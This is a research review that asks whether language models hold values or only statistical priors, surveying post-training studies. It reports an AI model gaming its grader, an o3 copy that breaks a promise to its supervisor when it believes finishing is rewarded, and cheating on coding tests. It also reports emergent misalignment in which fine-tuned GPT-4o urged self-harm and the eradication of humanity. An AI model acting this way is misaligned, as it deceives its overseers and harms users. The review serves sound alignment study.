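That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. A better test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and made the model supply the distribution itself. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results. When the model described the population's answers directly, the distance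 was 0.22. This is still a sizeable error, but describing the population was more accurate than answering as individuals, even on the 25 questions that the model described worst.

The profiles failed partly because each one produced too little variation. In a separate check, the researchers asked the same profile the same question 50 times, and 57% of the profile-question pairs gave an identical answer every time. Real people who share six characteristics still disagree, and the model's own description of the population allows for disagreement.

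### How post-training widens the gap

Base models do this better than post-trained models, but still not well. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five targets. The average distance rose after post-training, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. They could follow the change stage by stage in OLMo 2 because its developers have released the whole training pipeline.

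| OLMo 2 after | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

More training of any kind might have had this effect, so they also tested a version of Qwen 2.5 that had received a large amount of further pretraining, mostly on code. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's. In another experiment, they took the change that fine-tuning had made to OLMo 2's parameters and added either part of it or 1.25 times it to the base model. The distance rose with the size of the change, reaching 0.410 at 1.25 times. The stages build on one another, however, so the table doesn't show what each would do alone.

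Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same contrast in the models' first-token probabilities when they asked for a random digit. The post-trained OLMo 3 assigned a 69% probability to the digit 3, while its base model assigned each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%.

Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding one answer at a time causes the problem, because a model can then do best by always repeating the highest-scoring answer. Raters may add to this if they give higher marks to text that seems familiar, an effect that Zhang, Yu and colleagues call typicality bias. The exponential formula for training with a KL penalty shows what such a bias would do. If the reward for a reply is α times the logarithm of its reference probability, the best policy is

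$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\alpha \log \pi_0(x)/\beta} = \pi_0(x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

When α is three times β, a 70/30 split becomes 97/3, the same effect as cutting the temperature to a quarter. In this case, the raters' approval depends on what is likely, so a reward learned from them would mix preference and likelihood from the start.

The collapse also shows that inferring preferences from an implicit reward can mislead. If a base model reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, and a post-trained version has a gap of 14 between the log probabilities of A and B, then with β = 1 the formula gives A an implicit reward about 13 higher than B's. But reversing the stated odds would reverse the sign of that difference, because training has made the model name whichever option is more likely, not favour the letter A.

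### Neither an estimate nor a value

When GPT-4o favours 42 as a random choice from 100 numbers, it isn't estimating how often a uniform draw gives 42, since a model that can describe a uniform distribution puts that at 1%. The behaviour isn't simply left over from pretraining either, since base models spread their choices more widely. A deflationist could still say that GPT-4o answers 42 because it expects an assistant to, but this only restates the behaviour unless the expectation is measured separately.

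The habit could still serve some purpose of the model's. Gu and colleagues tested a case in which it clearly defeats the purpose that the prompt supplies. They told three Gemini models, developed by Google, to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request. The prompt explained that an attacker would adapt to any pattern, so the model should choose each server equally often. They repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who has learned the pattern will attack the least-inspected server, and succeeds with probability

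$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server i receives. Uniform inspection holds the attacker to 75%. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 99.9% of the time.

A model's habit of leaving one server almost unguarded is no evidence that it values guarding the others. It also isn't good evidence that the model doesn't care about security, because the model may be unable to randomise on its own. Gu and colleagues found that frontier models can convert a supplied random seed into a sample from the required distribution. An experimenter could therefore offer the patrol agent a random number generator with a small penalty for using it. An agent trying to protect the servers would have a reason to use the generator despite the penalty.

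Some of these habits concern an option's position rather than its content. When Gu and colleagues asked models for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When they reordered the list as "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right". Being third on the list apparently matters more than the word itself, as with the loaded die.

A model's output can differ from its estimate without expressing a preference. The difference is better evidence of a preference if its direction depends on which outcome is good.

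### Predicting what people do in games

Post-training uses human approval, and people don't always act in ways they approve of. Post-training might therefore move a model from predicting what people do towards predicting what they think they should do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue for this view in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 decisions by people in repeated games.

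In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide money that lost value each round. In another, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, whether the product was good or bad. The others were price negotiations and ten-round versions of two simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. At each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". A model did well if these probabilities correlated with what people had chosen.

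In the repeated games, the base model had the higher correlation in 213 of the 235 comparisons, which left out pairs that rarely produced a valid answer or in which both models predicted poorly. The result reversed when people made a single decision in a simple game or chose between two lotteries.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
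| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated simple games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot simple games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. When both models received plain text, base models still won about five times as many comparisons on how well they predicted human choices in the repeated games, and the margin was similar when both received the chat format. Neither a general loss of ability nor the collapse onto single answers explains it. A loss of ability would have made post-trained models worse on the one-shot games too, and overconfident probabilities should weaken the correlation with human choices in every setting.

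Shapira and colleagues propose that people in repeated games bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which raters would not reward in an assistant. In one-shot games, there are no earlier moves to retaliate against, so people behave more as theory recommends. The first round of a repeated game has no earlier moves either, and the bargaining results support this part of the explanation. Post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

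The part about approval has much weaker support. The study measures what is normative by closeness to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, the equilibrium correlated at 0.41 with post-trained models' predictions and at 0.28 with base models' predictions. But the equilibrium can differ from what people approve of. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the equilibrium, though many people would think better of a player who cooperated. A model that had moved towards approval should overestimate cooperation in this game, while one that had moved towards equilibrium should overestimate betrayal.

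Correlation can't show which has happened, because it stays the same when every prediction shifts by the same amount. A model that predicted 20 percentage points too much cooperation in every game could still correlate perfectly with human choices. Researchers would have to compare average predictions with average choices, and ask a separate group of people which moves they approve of.

The lottery results are also hard to explain under the approval reading, since a lottery has no other player to treat fairly or unfairly. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes models better at giving textbook answers, which would help with lotteries and one-shot games because textbooks discuss both at length. The poor results in later rounds might then come from post-trained models making less use of a long history, regardless of what raters think of retaliation.

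It also isn't clear whether post-training changed the models' estimates of people or only their answers. Base models won by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation with a version of the prompt that explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do, so asking a post-trained model to forecast doesn't stop it from doing worse. But the researchers measured the probability of a single answer, and Jang and colleagues found that these probabilities fail to reflect what models can describe. An experimenter could instead ask the post-trained model what percentage of people would reject a given offer after a given history. An accurate reply would mean that the estimate had survived post-training and that something else was shaping the single answers.

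### From the average towards the ideal

A more direct approach is to ask a model separately what is usual and what would be best. The psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues reported in 2020 that what comes to people's minds reflects both how common it is and how good it is. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4. For example, they asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. The replies averaged 3.36 for the average, 1.85 for the ideal and 3.25 for the first number, which was therefore slightly on the ideal side of the average. The first number fell on the ideal side in 24 of 36 categories, more often than chance would predict.

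However, 26 of the 36 "first numbers" were between 2.4 and 4.1, regardless of the question. For calories eaten in a day, the average was 2,400, the ideal 2,000 and the first number 3.7. For the percentage of students who cheat in an exam, the average was 67.3 and the first number 3.35. Most of the categories were bad things, such as lies and parking tickets, for which the ideal is lower than the average. A program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side of the average in 26 of the 36 categories, two more than GPT-4 did. The early result can therefore be explained without ideals. When asked to be spontaneous, GPT-4 may simply have given a common small number, much as a request for a random number produces 42.

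The later version, published as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), is more convincing. Its prompts cover 500 concepts and use direct questions, such as how many hours of television a person watches, without mentioning first thoughts. GPT-4's answer fell on the ideal side of the average in 304 of 444 cases (68%), leaving out failed prompts and cases where the average equalled the ideal.

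Quantities with a few very high values pose a different problem. If 80% of drivers get no parking tickets in a year and 20% get five, the average is one and the ideal is zero. A model that simply names the most common value will say zero, and its answer will look as if it were pulled from the average toward the ideal. Comparing each answer with the most common value as well as the average would remove this ambiguity.

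Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The table gives the share of answers on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Post-training raised the share in all five, which is better evidence than the games of a move towards what people approve of. But the rise is modest, and part of it could come from changes in the averages and ideals, which each model supplied itself. Most of the drift was already present in the larger base models, and it could come from what people choose to write about. A page about sleep is likely to mention eight hours because doctors recommend it, whether or not most readers sleep that long. A base model could then predict the text accurately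 and still be wrong about how people behave, without favouring anything. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' summary of the work, lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", controls for most of these problems. With no information about the hobby, GPT-4 estimated the average at zero hours a week. They then gave it the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one condition, the prompt said that glubbing was healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it. In another, fewer hours earned better grades. A control condition had no grades. They ran each condition 100 times, asking for the first number of hours that came to mind, and asked for the average in separate prompts.

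The averages GPT-4 gave were close to the true ones in every condition, but the numbers it picked shifted towards whichever end had the better grades. A favourite number can't explain this, because the direction of the shift changed with the grades. A few very high values can't explain it either, because a bell curve is symmetric. The model could state what was usual, but its answers still leaned towards what the prompt described as good.

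This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model's output can respond to evaluation separately from frequency. It is weaker evidence that the model has values of its own, because the prompt supplied the evaluation. The grades may also just draw attention to one end of the list. An experimenter could test this by replacing them with colours that track the hours equally well, or by attributing the grades to a company that profits from unhealthy hobbies. If the answers still followed the company's grades, the model would be responding more to the label "A+" than to what is good for anyone. GPT-4 naming a high number also doesn't make anyone glub more, so the shift doesn't bring about the outcome recommended in the prompt.

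The same tendency could do harm when people want a forecast. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and set a patient's discharge time from a list of four symptoms. In 26 of 35 cases, its answer differed from its separate estimate of the average recovery time in the direction of the ideal, which was usually shorter. A discharge time is partly a decision, so it is reasonable for aims to influence it somewhat. That influence would be a mistake if the hospital used the number to plan how many beds it needs.

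Sivaprasad and colleagues add that the size of the drift in models doesn't correlate with its size in people (a correlation of −0.02), and conclude that models' ideals may differ from ours. But their measure is fragile because it divides the drift by the distance between the average and the ideal, which can be tiny. In the early table, television scores 0.07, while car washes, with an average of 12.02 a year and an ideal of 12, score 434. A few scores that large could hide a real correlation.

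### The coin that lands on the preferred task

The glubbing prompt specified what was good, but in an experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only evaluation available was the one that post-training had given the assistant. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The task is to work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible if it lands tails. The message stops just before the user says how the coin landed, and the model continues it.

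The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated this with 50 messages, pairing each of five tasks the assistant prefers with each of five it dislikes, and switching which task went with heads. The model usually gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. Its base model stayed near 50%.

Because the experiment switched the sides, a habit like GPT-4o's of answering "heads" would cancel out. The base model's even split makes it unlikely that the lean simply comes from how coin flips turn out in human writing. The model was also writing the user's words, which is unusual because post-training teaches it to write the assistant's. A model that only predicted what a user would report about a fair coin should have stayed near 50% after post-training too.

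Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the assistant's. It may have learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the assistant prefers. Or the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, including other people's lines. The second is the closest to a deflationary account, because it replaces a preference with an expectation about stories. But even on this account, we need to know what the assistant prefers to predict which way the coin will land.

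Another possible explanation is that the model avoids harmful text. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. A model that avoids text likely to lead to dangerous content would favour heads in the dice example without ranking tasks in general. An experimenter could test this with pairs of harmless tasks, one of which the assistant usually chooses over the other. Harm avoidance predicts an even split, whereas all three of the researchers' explanations predict an uneven one.

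The experimenter should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the coin in the message is to land heads. If the answer is 50%, the model's continuation departs from its estimate toward the outcome it prefers. If the answer is 90%, the preference has affected the estimate too, much as wanting a team to win can make a fan too confident that it will. Either result would be hard to explain with training frequencies alone.

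### Changing the internal states

Behaviour can't directly show whether a model has separate internal states for how likely an outcome is and how good it is. Mazeika and colleagues used probes to find information about an outcome's utility inside models, but finding this information doesn't show that a model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the internal state and see what else changes.

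Marks and colleagues review several experiments of this kind on character traits. Templeton and colleagues found internal features that are active when people in a text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding these features to a model's activity made the assistant behave the same way. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and identified a feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. The harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it.

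These results are causal, but they don't separate preference from probability. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm could make the assistant favour sarcasm, or it could raise the model's estimate that the speaker is sarcastic, and either would produce more sarcastic replies. Some features appear only after post-training. They made up less than 1% of the total in one study, and they often relate to refusals or to handling false information. They would be natural places to look for something that post-training added, though a feature for refusal might only represent that a refusal is coming.

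Testing the distinction requires outcomes that are likely but unwelcome, such as a traffic jam at rush hour, or unlikely but welcome, such as the return of a lost ring. Researchers would first look for one internal state that tracks the model's choices among such outcomes and another that tracks its probability estimates, then edit each in turn.

| Edit | If evaluation and probability are separate | If the model has only estimates |
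|---|---|---|
| Make the lost ring's return register as better | The model pays more to get it back, and its stated chance of return stays about the same | Its willingness to pay changes only as far as its estimates do |
| Make the return register as likelier | The model bets more on it, but still ranks a certain return where it did before | Both its bets and its ranking of certain outcomes change |

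The separation needn't be perfect, since wishful thinking would let the first edit partly affect the stated chance. The coin-flip messages could provide a further check. If the model leans towards heads because it prefers the dice problem, making that problem register as worse should move its probability for heads back towards 50%, even though the description of the coin hasn't changed.

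## Whether values learned from data are still values

Suppose researchers edited a model's internal states and did find one that tracks how good an outcome is, separate from any estimate of how likely it is. A deflationist could accept the result and answer that training put this state there, along with everything else in the model, so it is still a statistical prior. The answer depends on a general argument:

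1. A model's outputs come from a learned probability distribution.
2. The training data and the learner's inductive bias fix that distribution.
3. Nothing that the data and the inductive bias fully explain requires talk of values.

If all three premises are true, nothing a model does requires talk of values.

A model's outputs come from a learned distribution, which sampling settings can modify. A distribution only describes what a system tends to do, so it doesn't rule out that the system has values. For example, a regular customer may like soup even if a waiter can estimate the probability that she orders it on a cold day.

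The second premise is defensible if "data" includes the rewards from post-training and "inductive bias" covers everything else about training, including the order of the examples. But with terms this broad, nobody can use the premise to predict a model's behaviour without training the model.

The inference that a full explanation leaves no need for values is weak, because explaining where a state came from does not rule out an account of what it does. The Othello model's representation of the board came entirely from data and inductive bias, but that is no reason to deny that the model represents the board. Similarly, if a model had a state that did the job of a value, knowing how training produced that state would be no reason to deny that the model had a value.

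### Upbringing and present role

The premise also seems to imply that people have no values. A woman who returns a lost wallet may do so because her parents taught her to be honest and praised her when she was. Her genes and experiences presumably explain her honesty as fully as data and inductive bias explain a model's. A deflationist could accept that nobody has values, but that claim would not distinguish language models from people.

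Origins can still be useful evidence about what a state is. A boy's parents might pay him a pound each time he tells the truth. If he grows up, the payments stop, and he still tells the truth when it puts him at a disadvantage, he values honesty. If he starts lying, he probably valued the money. The payments are part of his history in both cases, but what his honesty depends on now differs.

Counting the behaviors a child was praised for isn't enough to predict what the child will learn. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, whereas a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, even though the two children may do much the same things.

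The comparison with upbringing has limits. A child is born with hunger, pain and attachments, while a network starts from random numbers. Someone might hold that values have to grow out of needs like these. That is a serious view, but it needs a defence beyond the argument from data and inductive bias. A more troublesome difference is that upbringing usually leaves a person with roughly one set of values, while pretraining leaves a network able to write as people with very different values. So even if learned values can be real values, we need to know which of the values in a network are the assistant's, and when it acquired them.

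### What pretraining leaves in the finished model

Some differences between pretrained models unexpectedly survive in the reward models that stand in for human raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In their earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons.

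Across 54 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Word frequency alone explains this reversal poorly, because a model that was simply more likely to produce "success" should have ranked it higher both times. The pattern didn't reverse for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those differences may reflect only a bias towards the words themselves.

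The pretrained models' probabilities showed the same split between achievement and relationships. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off and never closed. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. Another pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training deliberately preserved some of the original model's language ability.

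One-word answers are weak evidence of what a model values, but the result matters for interpreting the formula that multiplies a reference distribution by an exponential of the reward. If the reward model also carries over preferences from pretraining, then treating the reference as pretraining's contribution and the reward as what people wanted attributes some of pretraining's influence to human raters.

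In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for character traits in copies of OLMo 3 saved at 17 points in its pretraining. For each trait, they had the model write about a character who had it and one who had the opposite trait, then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. The resulting persona vector is a direction that researchers can add to the model's activity to make its text, for example, more evil or more sycophantic. They found usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors may have formed even sooner, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherently. Vectors from these early copies still steered the finished assistant, though the earliest pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones.

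The evidence shows that post-training works with traits the network could already represent. This is a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". A model needs a representation of cruelty to write any villain and to recognise a cruel request, so we can't predict how kind the assistant will be from finding a direction for evil early in training.

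*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked how OLMo 3's priorities changed during post-training. It used about 44,000 user requests, each setting two of 265 values against each other, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A second model scored how strongly each reply favoured either value, and the researchers fitted a ranking to the scores. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

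These shifts partly reflect how often the model refuses. For some values, the reply that best expresses the value is a refusal, so a model that refuses more often will seem to hold all of those values more strongly. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the values still tended to move together, though less so. A model can become more willing to grant risky requests and still be harder to push into cruelty, so these results need not conflict with the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, which found that direct preference optimisation made the same model harder to steer towards evil.

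A side experiment in the study shows how little a data set determines by itself. The researchers trained a copy of the model on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was the safer one. The model became less safe, because even the preferred replies were much less safe than what it would have written on its own.

The most direct test of origin is to change pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, designed a character from a written set of principles and had another model write short first-person reflections in the character's voice. They inserted these into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, including all those a classifier had rated harmful, and trained models of 3 billion parameters. One model's data included the reflections throughout pretraining, and another's only near the end. Both then received the same post-training.

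In dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, the model whose training included the character from the start prioritized truthfulness and justice. The other prioritized learning and creativity, as did models trained without the reflections. The reflections made up only about half a percent of the training tokens. Both models were trained to predict exactly the same set of tokens, so training frequency can't explain why their priorities differed. The order of the data caused the difference, which makes it an effect of inductive bias.

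Early training wasn't sufficient, though, as its benefits shrank when post-training used ordinary assistant replies instead of replies in the character's voice. Presumably the network had still learned the character, but post-training had not taught it to respond as that character in the assistant role. The tests also compared only the probabilities of two written options, so they don't show what the models would do to bring about the option they favoured.

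### Emergent misalignment

Post-training can also change a model's behavior far beyond what the training data cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in reply to prompts unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. This is now called emergent misalignment, and other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and training that rewards cheating on tests.

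Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen such data sets. For twelve of the sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. So the bad answers cause the effect, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

Training frequencies don't clearly predict this result. The insecure code contains no remarks about humanity, so counting patterns in the fine-tuning data gives no reason to expect hostile ones. A deflationist can point to the pretraining text, where people who sabotage code may also tend to write malicious things. But careless programmers surely write far more insecure code than saboteurs do, and counting who writes what doesn't show which association the model will learn.

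*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports a small test that trained OLMo 3 on buggy code and tried to predict how the model's values would shift, using only the data and the model as it was before this training. Predictions from a separate program that represents the meaning of text failed because it registered only harmless coding questions. Predictions from OLMo 3's own internal activity on the same examples correlated moderately with the actual changes. The data's effect on OLMo 3's values seems to have depended on how this particular model represented the data.

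In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the pattern was present before the narrow training. They compared the harmlessness of the pretrained and misaligned models' answers to each question and found an average correlation of about 0.3. The models' internal activity on each question, recorded before the narrow training, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores. The starting model therefore explains part of the pattern but not all of it, since different narrow data sets worsened different answers.

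In work relevant to inductive bias, Soligo and colleagues found that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to be harmful only in the domain of its training examples, and that the general solution is more stable. This comes close to the missing comparison between "tell the truth" and "tell the truth when someone might check", though it concerns harm, not honesty. If good conduct generalises as readily as bad, which the finding doesn't establish, a developer could get broad honesty from fairly narrow examples.

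Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character that the network already represents, the model picks up on the intent that the data imply, or the breadth of the misalignment comes from the training process itself. Each has support from different models and data, and nobody has yet tested them against one another. Some of the reported results may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in reply length explained most of an apparent cure, in which a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once.

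Frequencies predict some emergent misalignment, but only when combined with the structure that a network has already learned. So far, the most compact description of that structure uses terms for character traits, such as malice, which makes it harder for a deflationist to leave such terms out.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues make characters the centre of their account. On the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to write as many different characters, and post-training changes how much weight each has as a candidate for the Assistant. To predict what a training example will do, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. In symbols, if w(c | x) is the weight of character c after the prompt x, the probability of a reply y is

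$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c w(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

and training on the reply changes the weights as Bayes' rule would:

$$w_{\text{new}}(c \mid x) = \frac{w(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The table applies this to one example of insecure code, with invented numbers and only three characters.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after one example |
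|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and helpful | 90% | 2% | 29% |
| Careless | 9% | 40% | 58% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 13% |

Carelessness remains the likelier explanation, but the weight on malice has still risen thirteenfold. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would probably have written it and the weights would barely have moved. Experiments with a technique called inoculation prompting support this. When researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code and trained the model on essentially the same replies, it did not become broadly misaligned.

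Marks and colleagues cite other results that are hard to explain as counting. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, wrote that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

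The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. In the table's example, ten pieces of insecure code would raise the weight on malice to about 99%. A real data set contains far more than ten, so by the formula a model trained on it would be malicious everywhere. Real models are much more uneven. Zhang and colleagues mention harmlessness scores that range from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others. Marks and colleagues themselves think treating fine-tuning purely as Bayesian conditioning is "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence".

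Even as an approximation, the account helps distinguish priors from values by putting them at different levels. The weights on the characters are prior-like, because they concern who is speaking and should change with evidence about the speaker. A character's aims are value-like, and they help determine what that character says, which is described by P(y | x, c). In the story of Linda and David, the network might at first give 60% to a selfish David and 40% to a generous one. The 60% is the network's probability that the David in this story is the selfish one, and it doesn't affect how much the selfish David wants the job.

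The two levels can produce the same average behaviour. Suppose that an assistant tells customers the truth about 70% of the time. The network may be torn between an honest character, who tells the truth 95% of the time and has a weight of 70%, and a dishonest one, who tells it 10% of the time. Or there may be a single character whose honesty gives way in three cases out of ten. What happens later in the same conversation can help to separate them. With two candidates, a true first answer is evidence for the honest one and raises the chance of a true second answer to 91%, while a lie lowers it to 20%. With one weak-willed character whose lapses are independent, the chance stays at about 70%. (People who have lied once often lie again to cover it, so an experimenter should use unrelated questions.)

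A deflationist could therefore be right that the weights encode only statistical priors, but wrong to conclude that the characters the model produces have no values. If the honest character would send a letter when the chat failed, and would accept a greater sacrifice when the customer had more to lose, its honesty functions as a value, regardless of how the network learned to assign that character its probability.

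The persona selection model risks explaining too much. If fine-tuning on insecure code had left models friendly, someone could have said that most people who write insecure code are friendly but careless, and counted that as a success for the theory. The theory therefore needs predictions made in advance. For the same reason, inoculation prompting is better evidence than emergent misalignment, since the replies stay nearly the same and only what they imply about the speaker changes.

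### Aims that no character had

A more serious objection, which Marks and colleagues raise themselves, is that reinforcement learning may do more than select among characters. Networks that started from random parameters have reached superhuman level at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate, so any aims they have can't come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different. Post-training mostly draws out what a model can already do, and reusing a network's existing ability to write as characters with goals is a simpler way to fit the training than building a new one. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. But they expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training.

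*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. The researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They tested whether the model does what its developers want or what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its work. Because these usually coincide, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Both versions were then given a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

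| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

This is like the case of the boy and his pound coins. The late copy is honest 91% of the time under one belief and 13% under the other, so its honesty depends mostly on what it believes will score well. Honesty functions as a means to a good score, and the pursuit of that score stays fixed when the belief changes, as a value should. By the functional test, this unwanted pursuit is more like a value than anything the early copy has.

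The result has some limits. The documents mention honesty often, which may have made both versions of the early copy more honest. In 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as one style of loop over another, the lean towards the grader also grew on average, but the amount varied between tests. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

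It is also unclear whether any character already had this aim. Human writing contains many students who write what the examiner wants to read, and reinforcement learning may have given one of them more weight. If so, the model should also have picked up other traits of such people, just as training on insecure code also produced malice. When the researchers tested conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's leanings changed comparatively little. This is slight evidence against the model having become a general flatterer, although a model that had become more deferential to both sides would also show no change.

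The essay *RL creates split personas* offers a different account, without new experiments. If training rewards cheating in some complicated coding tasks, it pushes the model towards two lessons, that cheating is fine and that cheating is fine in tasks like these. Other training cancels the first lesson but leaves much of the second. The model ends up with a well-behaved character for conversation and a ruthless one for hard coding tasks, and more training in good conduct might never affect the ruthless one.

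Split characters explain why a model can behave well in most settings and badly in one. They explain less well why Højmark and colleagues could change the late copy's behaviour so much without changing the task, since a character tied to a type of task should appear whenever the task does. According to the essay, both accounts may be correct for different kinds of misbehaviour. Either would weaken the case that the model has a standing value of honesty, because it would be honest only in some settings or only while honesty was to its advantage.

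### Whose values they are

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an assistant's aims are located. At one end, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and all the aims belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network is an alien creature with aims of its own, and it plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. Researchers call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. In between, the network has no grand plans but has learned a rule for switching between characters.

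Behaviour outside conversations gives a little evidence against the idea that an alien with its own plans is playing the Assistant. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a data file and went on writing the file, much as a base model would. We might expect an alien to show some sign of its plans once it no longer had to play the Assistant. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to make coin flips favour the tasks that the Assistant prefers, which suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than the Assistant's own lines.

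The operating-system view fits best with saying that an assistant's values are real and belong to a character. But the character might still be the network's puppet. One reply is that the network is part of the agent, which seems reasonable unless the network has a further aim that determines how it uses its representation of the Assistant's aims. In that case, the character's values won't be enough to predict what the system does.

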